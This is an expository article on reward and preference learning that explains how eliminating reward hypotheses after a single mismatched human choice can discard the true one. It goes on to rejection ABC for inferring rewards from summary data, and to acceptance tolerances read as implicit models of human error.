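# Eliminating reward hypotheses that fail to predict human choices

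## How one choice can eliminate a reward hypothesis

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what a person wants from their choices. Market researchers use it to estimate how buyers trade price against quality. In artificial intelligence, it is often called reward learning. A robot or a language model needs a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, and engineers may find it easier to infer that function from human choices than to write it by hand. One family of methods starts with a set of candidate reward functions and discards any that predict a choice the person did not make. These methods are fast and easy to follow, and they work well when people choose exactly as the method assumes. But people also misread, misclick and lose concentration, and a single mistake of this kind can make the method discard the correct candidate.

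A *reward hypothesis* is a candidate reward or utility function that might describe what a person wants. It can predict behaviour only when combined with a *choice rule*, which is an assumption about how the person's rewards determine their choices. The simplest choice rule is that the person always takes the option with the highest reward. A *mismatch* is an observed choice that differs from the one a hypothesis and its choice rule predict.

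Much of the work on reward learning uses a looser rule. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a number β controls how steeply. This is usually called Boltzmann rationality. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a person with β = 0 picks at random, and a person with infinite β always picks the best option. Discarding a hypothesis after one mismatch makes sense only if β is infinite, because with any smaller value the person may choose a worse option.

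### Nine hypotheses about a flat

Suppose a person looking for a flat cares about two things, rent and commute. Each flat has a score on both, and a higher score is better. Nine reward hypotheses give rent a weight of w = 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, and give commute a weight of 1 − w. The person's true weight is w = 0.6.

A program can look for w by offering a person pairs of flats. In each pair, one flat is better on rent by a points and the other is better on commute by b points. A person who always takes the better flat takes the cheaper one exactly when wa > (1 − w)b, or equivalently when w > b/(a + b). Offering a pair is therefore a way to ask whether w is above t, where t = b/(a + b), and taking the cheaper flat means yes. If one flat is 9 points better on rent and the other is 11 points better on commute, t is 0.55. For a person with w = 0.6, the rent advantage is worth 5.4 points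 and the commute advantage 4.4, so the right answer is yes, by a margin of one point.

### Elimination as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a choice c should change the probability of a hypothesis h:

P(h | c) = P(c | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(c | h′) × P(h′) over all hypotheses h′]

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the choice, and P(c | h), the likelihood, is the probability that a person described by h would make choice c. *Hard elimination* means permanently removing a hypothesis once it fails a fixed test against observed choices. The strictest test allows no mismatches, in which case hard elimination is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for every choice the hypothesis predicts and 0 for every other choice.

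Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, estimates how much weight a buyer gives to each feature of a product from choices between whole products. In the polyhedral version, each choice eliminates the combinations of weights that disagree with it, and the remaining combinations form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, explained this elimination as an application of Bayes' rule. If all combinations start out equally probable, and a choice has likelihood 1 under those that agree with it and 0 under the others, then the remaining combinations stay equally probable and the others get probability zero.

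Once a hypothesis has a probability of zero, no later choice can raise it, because the old probability P(h) is a factor in the numerator. A hypothesis with a very small probability can still recover. If its odds are one in a million, they double each time the person makes a choice that is twice as likely under it as under its rivals, and twenty such choices bring them to about even. This is why statisticians commonly advise against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a truth of logic.

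Hard elimination is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A full Bayesian update has to track a probability for every hypothesis. When the weights are continuous, it often requires integration over many dimensions, which, according to *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, reduces the selection of the next question to impractical enumeration. A solid of surviving weights is quick to update. A finite list is simpler still, since the program only has to store the survivors and doesn't have to return to old data. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), an early source of the idea in artificial intelligence, presented a rule-learning method that finds every rule consistent with the examples without backtracking. It does this by eliminating the candidates that conflict with each new example.

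Elimination also needs few questions. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied a procedure that always asks the question that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly, then drops those the answer contradicts. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set, so N hypotheses require at least log₂ N questions, and Nowak gave conditions under which the procedure stays within a constant factor of that number. With good splits, nine weights need at most four questions and a million hypotheses need about twenty.

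### One slip and two kinds of failure

If the person with w = 0.6 answers six questions and makes a mistake on the fourth, the program still treats all six answers as true.

| Question | Answer | Weights that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Is w above 0.25? | yes | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Is w above 0.35? | yes | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Is w above 0.45? | yes | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Is w above 0.55? | no (a slip) | 0.5 |
| Is w above 0.65? | no | 0.5 |
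| Is w above 0.75? | no | 0.5 |

The fourth answer removes w = 0.6, the hypothesis that in fact describes the person. Such a removal is called *false elimination*. The weight 0.5 now has probability 1, and the two remaining answers seem to confirm it. They are equally consistent with 0.6, but 0.6 is no longer in the set, and nothing in the six answers reveals the error.

Suppose the program then repeats the question at t = 0.55 and the person answers correctly. That yes answer removes w = 0.5, the only remaining hypothesis, and leaves the set empty. Every term in the denominator of Bayes' rule is now zero, so the rule no longer gives a result.

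These failures affect a user very differently. An empty set shows that something has gone wrong, but not what. A slip can empty the set, and so can *misspecification*, where no available hypothesis can reproduce the observed behaviour under the assumed choice rule. (A person who also cares about street noise may fit none of the nine weights.) The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* discusses both causes and warns that a single misclassified example can upset the whole system. If the program is instead left confident in a wrong hypothesis, the user sees no sign of the error, and the program goes on to recommend flats for somebody with slightly different tastes.

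The type of failure depends on which question the person slips on. With these six questions in this order, a single slip at 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.75 leaves the set empty, because another answer contradicts it. A single slip at 0.55 leaves only the wrong weight 0.5, and one at 0.65 leaves only the wrong weight 0.7. These silent failures come from the two questions closest to the true weight, where the person is nearest to indifference and perhaps most likely to slip.

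Efficient questioning makes it even rarer for an error to reveal itself by leaving no feasible weights. The deterministic polyhedral method that Toubia and colleagues set out to improve selects its questions so that some feasible weights always remain. After one wrong answer, they wrote, the estimates "can never converge to the true value", and can get no closer than the edge of the cut, which is 0.5 in the flat example. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for robots that learn from people's rankings of pairs of movements. Without a safeguard, one false answer excludes the true reward from that round and every later round. Their method also asks only about pairs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, so some hypotheses survive any single answer. This rule saves questions, but it also means that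 a program with one weight left will not ask again at 0.55 and so will not get the answer that would have exposed the error.

### How often the true hypothesis survives

Call a question separating if the hypotheses still in the set disagree about it. Let e be the probability that the person slips on any one question, and let n be the number of separating questions. The true hypothesis survives only if all n answers are right, and if slips are independent the probability of that is

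(1 − e)^n

The probability that the true hypothesis survives all n questions is 0.36 when the slip rate e is 5% and n = 20. It falls to 0.12 if e rises to 10%, and to 0.08 if e stays at 5% but n rises to 50. Narrowing a million hypotheses to one takes about twenty questions, even if each question eliminates half of those remaining. So even the most efficient questioner eliminates the true hypothesis about two times in three at a 5% slip rate, which most people would consider low.

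The formula assumes that e is the same for every question and that one slip doesn't change the chance of another. Researchers still make this sort of assumption. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), which estimates attitudes to risk from choices between lotteries, takes response errors to be independent and identically distributed. The assumption affects how often the true hypothesis survives. If half of all people never slipped and the other half slipped on 10% of questions, the average rate would still be 5%, but the true hypothesis would survive twenty questions for 56% of people rather than 36%. There is some evidence that people don't divide this neatly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how the same annotators scored similar prompts in two datasets of the kind developers use to train language models, and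 found that inconsistency was routine for the typical annotator, not confined to a few unreliable ones.

A value of e near 5% seems realistic for easy questions. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of the students in each of four professions chose a dominated job, meaning one that was worse than its alternative in at least one respect and better in none. The researchers kept these students in the data because they reasoned that an odd choice may reflect a legitimate decision rule, so some of these choices may not be slips.

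Close choices are much less reliable. When subjects in *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated a choice on which they had been nearly indifferent, they chose the same way in 70.8% of cases, and the paper describes reversal rates of up to a third as common in its field. If preferences stayed the same and each choice had an independent probability e of being a mistake, the two choices would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and 70.8% agreement would imply that e was about 18%. At that rate, the true hypothesis would have about a 0.02 chance of correctly predicting all the answers to twenty questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar figure for comparisons of AI responses. Ten participants preferred the same response after three days in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where the original preference had been slight. The sample is small, and some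 participants may really have changed their minds.

Close choices matter here because an efficient questioner seeks them out. The polyhedral method looks for questions on which a person with the currently estimated weights would be roughly indifferent, a property Toubia and colleagues call choice balance. As the estimate approaches the truth, the real person becomes roughly indifferent too. In the flat example, if a and b always add up to 20, the better flat wins by 20 points times the distance between w and t, which is seven points at t = 0.25 and one point at t = 0.55. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would choose the worse flat less than one time in a thousand when the gap is seven points, but 27% of the time when it is one point. The true weight would survive all six questions with probability 0.48.

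### Slips and systematic errors

So far we have considered only the *slip*, a random error in choosing that is independent of the person's other errors. Psychologists have long included such errors in their models of choice. The review *Noise in Cognition* describes general lapses, or "tremble noise", in which a person gives a response other than the intended one. It also describes noise in the person's private estimates, which makes responses more variable when two options are close.

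A *systematic error* is a departure from the choice rule that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. Suppose the adverts quote rent by the week, and this makes every difference in rent feel a third smaller than it is. A person with w = 0.6 will then choose exactly as a person with w = 0.5 would. The answers to the six questions are again yes, yes, yes, no, no, no, but this time the person made no slips.

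Repeating questions separates the two cases. Nowak considered asking every question several times and taking the majority answer. With a slip rate of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This raises the chance that the true hypothesis survives twenty questions from 0.12 to 0.57, but requires sixty answers instead of twenty. Nowak assumed that repeated answers are independent. The renter with the weekly adverts violates that assumption completely, answering no every time to a question at t = 0.55, so the majority is as wrong as any single answer.

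Assuming that the person is noisier does not help either. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard reward learning uses one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying β so that the learned reward does not fit artifacts of bias. For the renter, lowering β for every choice makes the estimate of w less certain but leaves it centred on 0.5.

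With real data it can be hard to tell random errors from real violations of a theory. Birnbaum, in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each choice four times so that a statistical model could estimate the rates of the two separately. In most applications nobody collects that many repetitions. Errors that lean in one direction don't settle the question either. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) showed in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that when noise in a person's preferences combines with noise in their responses, someone who maximises expected value can appear systematically averse to risk.

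### Four repairs

Designers have four main ways to keep a mismatch from eliminating a hypothesis. A *tolerance* is the largest distance between simulated and observed behaviour at which a program still accepts a hypothesis. A *mismatch budget* is the number of mismatches a hypothesis may have before the program eliminates it. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) sketches one in an appendix, as a cap on the fraction of wrong answers, but otherwise leaves response errors out of its scope. A *likelihood floor* is a lower bound on the probability that a hypothesis assigns to any single observed choice, so that a mismatch lowers the hypothesis's own probability without taking it to zero. A *retention floor* is a lower bound on a hypothesis's weight, however much evidence counts against it.

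Any of these, if the designer sets it generously enough, can keep w = 0.6 in the set after the slip at 0.55, and later correct answers can then restore it. The renter's choices from the weekly adverts will never restore it, because w = 0.5 fits all of them.

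## Rejection sampling of reward parameters from summaries of behaviour

The program that helped the renter recorded every choice separately, but many programs record only summaries of behaviour. A phone may store how long a journey took but not the route, and a website may log how long a user took to click on a menu item but not where the user looked. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) tries to infer rewards from such summaries. In its example, Alice chooses her route to work partly for the scenery. An observer knows only how long her commute takes and wants to learn which scenery she prefers.

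In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that explains it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the person follows the optimal policy, which extends the renter's choice rule (always take the better option) to a series of choices.

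### Why the likelihood is out of reach

If the observer can see Alice's whole path, the likelihood of a reward hypothesis is a product with one factor for each step. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, each factor is the Boltzmann probability of the action that the person took. If the observer sees only a summary, such as the duration, the path could have been any of those that fit it, and the likelihood becomes a sum:

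P(summary | θ) = the sum, over all possible paths, of P(summary | path) × P(path | θ)

Here θ stands for the reward parameters, the numbers that distinguish one reward hypothesis from another. The formula is exact, but the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million sequences of 12 moves and about 280 trillion sequences of 24. Sometimes the researcher cannot calculate even the individual terms, because they have a program that simulates behaviour but no formula for the probability of a given path.

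### Accept or reject

*Rejection ABC* (approximate Bayesian computation by rejection) replaces the sum with simulation. Applied to rewards, it has six steps:

1. Draw reward parameters θ from the prior, which describes what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data.
2. Find the optimal policy for a person with those rewards.
3. Simulate behaviour under that policy.
4. Reduce the simulated behaviour to the same kind of summary as the real data.
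5. Calculate the discrepancy, a number that measures how far the simulated summary is from the observed one.
6. Keep θ if the discrepancy is no larger than the tolerance ε, and otherwise discard it. Then go back to step 1.

The accepted draws approximate the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data. Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this loop to infer how an environment with known rewards behaves. They showed that the accepted draws come from the exact posterior if the tolerance ε is zero and the summary is sufficient, meaning it keeps all the data's information about the parameters. A larger tolerance makes the distribution more spread out, much as if the data contained extra error.

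Suppose Alice can take a motorway in 20 minutes or a forest road in 30, and θ is the number of extra minutes she would accept to take the forest road. She takes it whenever θ is above 10. The researcher considers all values of θ from 0 to 40 equally plausible. Alice's average commute over 20 days is 30 minutes, and the tolerance is one minute. The program rejects a draw of θ = 5, which produces a simulated average of 20 minutes, and accepts a draw of θ = 12, which produces 30. In the long run it accepts three quarters of its draws, and the accepted values are spread evenly between 10 and 40.

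Now suppose that Alice misses the forest turning once and ends up on the motorway. A test that required θ to predict every choice would eliminate every value, because her choices on 19 days fit only values above 10 and her choice on the other day fits only values below 10. But her average commute falls only to 29.5 minutes, which is within the tolerance, so her true θ survives.

This protection works only while slips are rare. If Alice misses the turning one day in five, her average settles at 28 minutes, and the program rejects the true θ however many days it records. Her slips are random, but they all lower the average because each one shortens her commute. Raising the tolerance to two minutes would keep the true θ, and so would making the simulated Alice miss the turning one day in five. But an average of 28 minutes would also fit an Alice who never slips and deliberately takes the motorway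 once a week, and the summary can't distinguish the two.

A summary can also be the same for different rewards. If a coastal road takes 30 minutes too, an Alice who loves the sea and an Alice who loves the forest leave identical records. No tolerance is small enough to separate them because, as *Modelling extremes using approximate Bayesian Computation* (2014) explains, the posterior given the chosen summary is the most accurate result available. Complete paths would separate these two, but some rewards would remain indistinguishable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour. For example, even a daily record of Alice's route would not reveal whether her θ is 12 or 35.

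### The cost of rejection in high dimensions

A researcher could try to separate the sea from the forest by recording more about each trip, such as distance, fuel use and number of stops. But a simulation then has to match all of these summaries. If it has a 10% chance of matching each one, independently of the others, it matches D summaries with probability 0.1^D. The program therefore needs an average of ten draws per acceptance with one summary, a thousand with three and ten billion with ten.

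Reducing the tolerance ε also lowers the acceptance probability. For small ε, this probability is proportional to ε^D, where D is the number of summaries, according to *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019). Halving the tolerance therefore doubles the number of simulations needed per accepted draw if there is one summary, and multiplies it by 1,024 if there are ten. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) gives a lower bound on this number that also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

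Matching choices one by one is an extreme case, because every choice adds a dimension. Suppose a person and a simulated chooser have the same rewards, and each answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. They agree on a given question with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. They agree on all 20 questions in 14% of simulations, but on all 200 questions in only about one simulation in 470 million. With 200 questions and a tolerance of zero, the program would reject almost every draw of the correct hypothesis.

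Rejecting θ once amounts to hard elimination only if the simulator has no randomness, like the first version of Alice, so that every repetition gives the same result. If the simulator is random, the program may draw the same θ again and accept it the second time, and the share of simulations that it accepts estimates the likelihood. In practice, though, a few thousand simulations will probably not include one that matches.

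Rejection sampling also becomes less efficient as the number of reward parameters grows. With six parameters, if the data narrow each one to a tenth of its prior range, only one draw in a million from the prior falls in the right region. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) describes rejection sampling as inefficient in this common situation, where the prior is much more spread out than the posterior.

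Statisticians usually keep the number of summaries small. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) describes the choice of summaries as a balance between low dimension and informativeness. This compromise is awkward for rewards, because dropping a summary may leave the researcher unable to tell apart hypotheses that it would have separated.

### Searching for good parameters

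Inferring rewards takes additional computation, because in step 2 the program must solve a reinforcement learning problem for every draw. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore use *Bayesian optimisation* instead of drawing θ from the prior. The program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the discrepancies it has found so far. For any untried θ, this model gives a predicted discrepancy m(θ) and a standard deviation s(θ), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The program next simulates behaviour at a θ where m(θ) is low or s(θ) is high.

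When the search ends, the program does not accept or reject anything. It gives each θ an approximate likelihood, equal to the estimated probability that its discrepancy is at most ε:

L(θ) = Φ((ε − m(θ)) ÷ s(θ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set ε to the lowest predicted discrepancy, so the best θ gets a likelihood of 0.5. A θ whose predicted discrepancy is two standard deviations above ε gets 0.023, about a twentieth as much. Every θ inside the search region gets a likelihood above zero, so the method downweights hypotheses without eliminating them. It excludes only values outside the region, whose boundaries the researchers choose in advance.

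Because ε depends on the best discrepancy, at least one hypothesis is always accepted, even if none of them describes the person. Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis get a similar result by doubling the tolerance whenever a full round of simulations produces no acceptances. Both rules prevent an empty set, but they also remove a sign that all the hypotheses may be wrong.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compare three ways to score a θ, each with the same search. The exact method adds up the probabilities of all plausible paths. The Monte Carlo method simulates paths under the optimal policy for θ and, for each observed summary, averages the probability that each path would produce it. The ABC method compares the simulated and observed summaries using the discrepancy, so it needs no formula for any of these probabilities.

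The Monte Carlo method can eliminate a hypothesis by accident. If none of the simulated paths could have produced an observed summary, the estimated probability of that summary is zero. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the summaries, so a single odd trip would make the whole likelihood zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski prevent this by adding 1/N to each estimate, where N is the number of simulated paths. This likelihood floor is 0.001 with 1,000 paths. An unmatched trip then lowers a hypothesis's likelihood by a factor of about a hundred relative to a rival that gives the trip a probability of 0.1, and the remaining trips can make up for it.

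### Recovering rewards in a grid world

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the three methods on a small artificial version of Alice's problem. A simulated traveller starts on a random cell at the edge of a square grid and walks to the centre, where it receives a large reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05. Some cells contain difficult terrain, such as swamp or mountains, and each type has its own penalty between 0 and −1. One move in twenty fails and takes the traveller to a random neighbouring cell. The observer knows the starting cell and the number of steps, and has to infer the terrain penalties.

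To compare running times, the researchers simulated 200 trips on grids of increasing size and timed the first step of each algorithm. The exact method slowed down rapidly as the grid grew. The Monte Carlo and ABC methods had similar running times and slowed down much less. The grids had no terrain, because detours around it would have made the paths too long for the exact method.

The researchers compared the methods' accuracy using two penalties (−0.33 and −0.67) or three (−0.25, −0.5 and −0.75) on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells. To accommodate the exact method, they kept only trips of at most 12 steps, which made up 97% of the data on the smaller grid and 93% on the larger. Over 30 repetitions, the three methods did not differ significantly in how closely they recovered the penalties, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with that many repetitions. All three did better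 than random guesses. The approximate methods also recovered the penalties reliably on larger grids, where the exact method could not run.

The experiment took place under ideal conditions. The same kind of simulator produced the data and tested the hypotheses, the true penalties lay inside the search region, and the traveller always followed the policy that the algorithm assumed. The failed moves resemble slips, but the simulator reproduced them at the correct rate. The experiment is therefore evidence that the computation works, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would still work with a real person's errors.

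It also produced an example of merged rewards, a typical case in which the methods identified the ratio of the two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain. This makes sense because a traveller who minds swamp twice as much as mountains may take much the same route whether the penalties are −0.3 and −0.6 or −0.5 and −1. On other grids, the trip lengths were enough to identify both penalties.

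The search used few simulations but a lot of computation. It tried 200 values of θ for two penalties and 600 for three. On a 9 by 9 grid, finding a policy for each value took 18,000 practice episodes, so the search with two penalties needed 3.6 million.

### Menu searches by real users

The tests on real people come from human-computer interaction. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, reused data from 21 people who had searched for a given item in eight-item menus. In about a tenth of the searches, the menu did not contain the item. They fitted an existing model in which a simulated user learns by reinforcement learning where to look and when to click or give up.

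Each simulation, including 20 million practice episodes, took about six hours. At that rate, 100,000 random draws would take one processor core 68 years. Bayesian optimisation needed 100 simulations for the first study and finished in 20 hours on 40 cores.

That first study inferred one parameter, how long the eye rests on an item, from the mean and spread of all search times. Earlier modellers had taken a value of 400 milliseconds from the literature, which gave a predicted mean search time of 1.49 seconds, compared with an actual mean of 0.92 seconds. The ABC estimate was 244 milliseconds, which gave a predicted mean of 0.93 seconds.

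Despite this close match, the model's predicted times were four to six times too long when the item was missing from the menu. Such searches were too rare to affect the overall average much. The researchers then compared the two kinds of search separately and added three features to the model: a delay for selecting an item, a chance of remembering the whole menu, and a chance of recognising neighbouring items through peripheral vision.

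| Model | Mean search time, item missing | Mean search time, item present |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,500 ms | 770 ms |
| With selection delay | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| With delay and memory | 570 ms | 980 ms |
| With delay, memory and peripheral vision | 640 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Real users | 490 ms | 970 ms |

The original model seems to be misspecified. The best value ABC found for it, 210 milliseconds, fitted neither kind of search well. Most of the improvement for missing items came when memory was added to the model. The researchers suspected that participants, who had seen some menus repeatedly, could sometimes tell at a glance that an item was not there.

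Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later fitted a similar model to the same data and mapped the full posterior for three parameters. Their best fit had a selection delay of 50 milliseconds, whereas the companion study had found about 300. Both models came close to the real search times. The models differ somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap suggests that this delay is hard to estimate from total search time. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also found that the delay and the eye's resting time were correlated in the posterior, since increasing either makes a search longer.

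None of these parameters describes what the users wanted. The chances of remembering a menu and of recognising a neighbouring item reflect limits of memory and vision. The resting time and the selection delay are mainly physical limits, although Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that they also act as reward parameters, because the simulated user loses reward for every millisecond. The researchers set the user's goals by hand, with a reward of 10,000 for finding the item or correctly giving up, and a penalty of 10,000 for giving up when the item was there. Only the terrain penalties in the grid world were preferences, and the travellers were simulated. So neither paper shows that ABC can recover a real person's preferences from a summary.

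### Inference by simulation since 2017

Much later work tries to avoid solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) blamed this inner step for the failure of Bayesian methods to scale beyond small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first infers how valuable each action is in each situation, then calculates the reward from those values in one step, which takes much less computation than going from rewards to values. But the method learns from demonstrations, so it does not solve Alice's problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise assumes that the observer has complete paths.

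Another approach, amortised inference, runs the simulations in advance. As *PriorGuide* (2025) describes it, researchers train a neural network once on many pairs of parameters and simulated data, and the network can then quickly estimate the parameters behind new data. *CogFormer* (2026) trains one network for many variants of a cognitive model, which could spare researchers the repeated fitting that the menu study required. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, 2024) uses a network in place of solving the decision problem itself. It applies this method to human data from three movement tasks and compares how well different cost functions explain the data. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so this is closer to inferring real people's rewards than the menu studies were.

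*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 candidate utility functions for how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Before interpreting the results for human participants, the researchers simulated 73 participants whose utility function they knew and checked whether their procedure could identify it. This tests the procedure as a whole rather than any single hypothesis. It can show that two utility functions are hard to tell apart, but only for simulated people who behave as the model assumes.

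Two more recent papers develop ABC further. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for Likelihood-Free inference in sequential sampling models* (Chen, 2024) gives each type of data, such as choices and response times, its own discrepancy, which helps to show when the types conflict. A single combined discrepancy could hide a conflict, much as the average search time hid the model's failure on missing items. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) extends the work of Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis to data that arrive over time. As in that work, the method infers how the environment behaves and treats the reward function as known.

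Kaski's group has gone further in modelling cognitive limits. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) infer how quickly a user forgets from the user's actions in a maze, using a weighted set of candidate values and precomputed policies. They recovered the correct memory limit from fewer than 100 steps, but all the users were simulated. With this kind of model, an observer could simulate Alice forgetting the turning and would have less reason to conclude that she dislikes the forest.

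Estimating many parameters remains difficult. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026), which fits robot simulators to real movements, notes that the computation needed for likelihood-free methods still grows quickly with dimension and that existing estimators target only a handful of parameters. Its own problems involve up to 39 physical parameters and a description of the surroundings with more than 16,000 dimensions.

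## What the acceptance tolerance assumes about human error

The tolerance ε in rejection ABC is an assumption about error, although researchers often treat it only as a compromise with computing time and make it as small as they can. Wilkinson (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, showed that the accepted draws come from the exact posterior of a slightly different model, in which the observed summary equals the simulator's output plus a random error no larger than ε.

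In Alice's case, a tolerance of one minute amounts to assuming that her recorded average is the simulated average plus an error equally likely to be any value between −1 and +1 minute.

### From a tolerance to an error distribution

Write the observed summary as

d = x + u

where x is the summary that the simulator produces at the person's true θ, and u is an error that does not depend on x. Let g be the probability density of u. The likelihood of θ is then

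P(d | θ) = the sum, over all possible simulated summaries x, of g(d − x) × P(x | θ)

with an integral in place of the sum if the summaries are continuous.

Now change the last step of rejection ABC. Instead of comparing the discrepancy with a tolerance, the program accepts a draw with probability g(d − x) ÷ c, where c is the largest value of g, so that the ratio never exceeds 1. The chance of accepting a given θ becomes

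P(accept | θ) = the sum over x of [g(d − x) ÷ c] × P(x | θ) = P(d | θ) ÷ c

Because the program draws θ from the prior, accepted values appear in proportion to P(θ) × P(d | θ) ÷ c. The constant c is the same for every θ, so it cancels when we divide by the total, leaving Bayes' rule for the model with the error included.

Ordinary rejection ABC is the case where the error density g is uniform between −ε and ε. It equals 1/(2ε) inside that range and zero outside, so g ÷ c is 1 or 0, which is the usual accept/reject rule. With several summaries, the error is uniform over the region that the distance measure and the tolerance define. Wilkinson applied this to a 1999 study of Y chromosomes that had used a tolerance of 10%. The sample contained 316 distinct genetic types, so the tolerance amounted to assuming that the true number was equally likely to be anything from 284 to 348 and could not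 be 349.

A hard threshold is a model of human error, and a strange one, because it treats all errors up to ε as equally probable and all larger errors as impossible. With a tolerance of one minute, an error of two minutes has a probability of zero, so the program eliminated Alice's true θ when she missed the forest turning one day in five and averaged 28 minutes.

The uniform error differs from Alice's actual slips in two other ways. It is as likely to lengthen her commute as to shorten it, while her slips only shorten it. It is also assumed to be independent of the simulator's output, but if Alice prefers the motorway, she never looks for the forest turning and so cannot miss it. These differences matter little here, because no θ below 10 produces an average near 28 minutes. They could matter more if she had several routes of similar length.

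The likelihood Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used in their search assumes the same uniform error. They took the tolerance ε from the search itself, so how much error the method allows depends on the data.

### Graded weights

The derivation works for any error density, so a researcher can replace the uniform one with a smooth curve, usually called a kernel. The program can also keep every draw and weight it by g(d − x). The table shows these weights, relative to an exact match, for four kernels. The Gaussian and exponential kernels have the same variance as a uniform error with a tolerance of one minute. The Epanechnikov kernel is a parabola that falls to zero at the tolerance.

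| Discrepancy | Hard threshold | Epanechnikov | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 minutes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0006 |

When Alice averages 28 minutes, every θ above 10 has a discrepancy of two minutes and every θ below 10 has a discrepancy of eight minutes. The Gaussian kernel gives the first group a weight of 0.0025 and the second about 10⁻⁴². After the program divides by the total, practically all the probability is correctly on values above 10. The hard threshold would have rejected every θ, and so would the Epanechnikov kernel, which has no tails. A smooth kernel therefore helps with large errors only if it has tails.

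Some of the reported advantage of smooth kernels may come from the smaller error variance they imply. An influential 2002 comparison found the Epanechnikov kernel more accurate than the hard threshold on the Y chromosome data. Wilkinson pointed out that both had used the same ε, which gives the Epanechnikov kernel an error variance of ε²/5, 60% of the threshold's ε²/3.

Graded weights also take up memory, because the program has to store many draws with tiny weights. Wilkinson mentions a procedure that solves this by dropping draws whose weight falls below a threshold, which brings back a form of elimination.

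A researcher who knows how an error arises can do better than any general-purpose kernel. In Wilkinson's fossil record example, a simulator generates the species that lived in each period, and each species has the same chance of leaving a fossil. The number of fossils then follows a binomial distribution, and the program can use that probability to accept or reject each simulation without a tolerance. Alice's slips have the same structure. If θ is above 10, she sets out for the forest road on all 20 days and misses the turning on each with probability e. The chance that she reaches it on exactly 16 days is 0.22 if e is 20% and 0.013 if e is 5%. Her true θ survives in both cases, and the program can estimate e together with θ. This works for slips because they follow a simple probability rule. To treat a systematic error the same way, the researcher would have to know which way it shifts choices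 and under what conditions.

In practice, researchers seldom know the error distribution. Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, consider it implausible that a difference between a few summaries could capture the true error of a complex simulator. They therefore replace g(d − x) with

exp(−w × loss(d, x))

where the loss can be any measure of disagreement and w sets how strongly it counts. Standard ABC is the special case where w is 1 and the loss is minus the logarithm of the kernel. A hard threshold then has a loss of zero inside the tolerance and infinity outside, and no positive w can soften an infinite loss.

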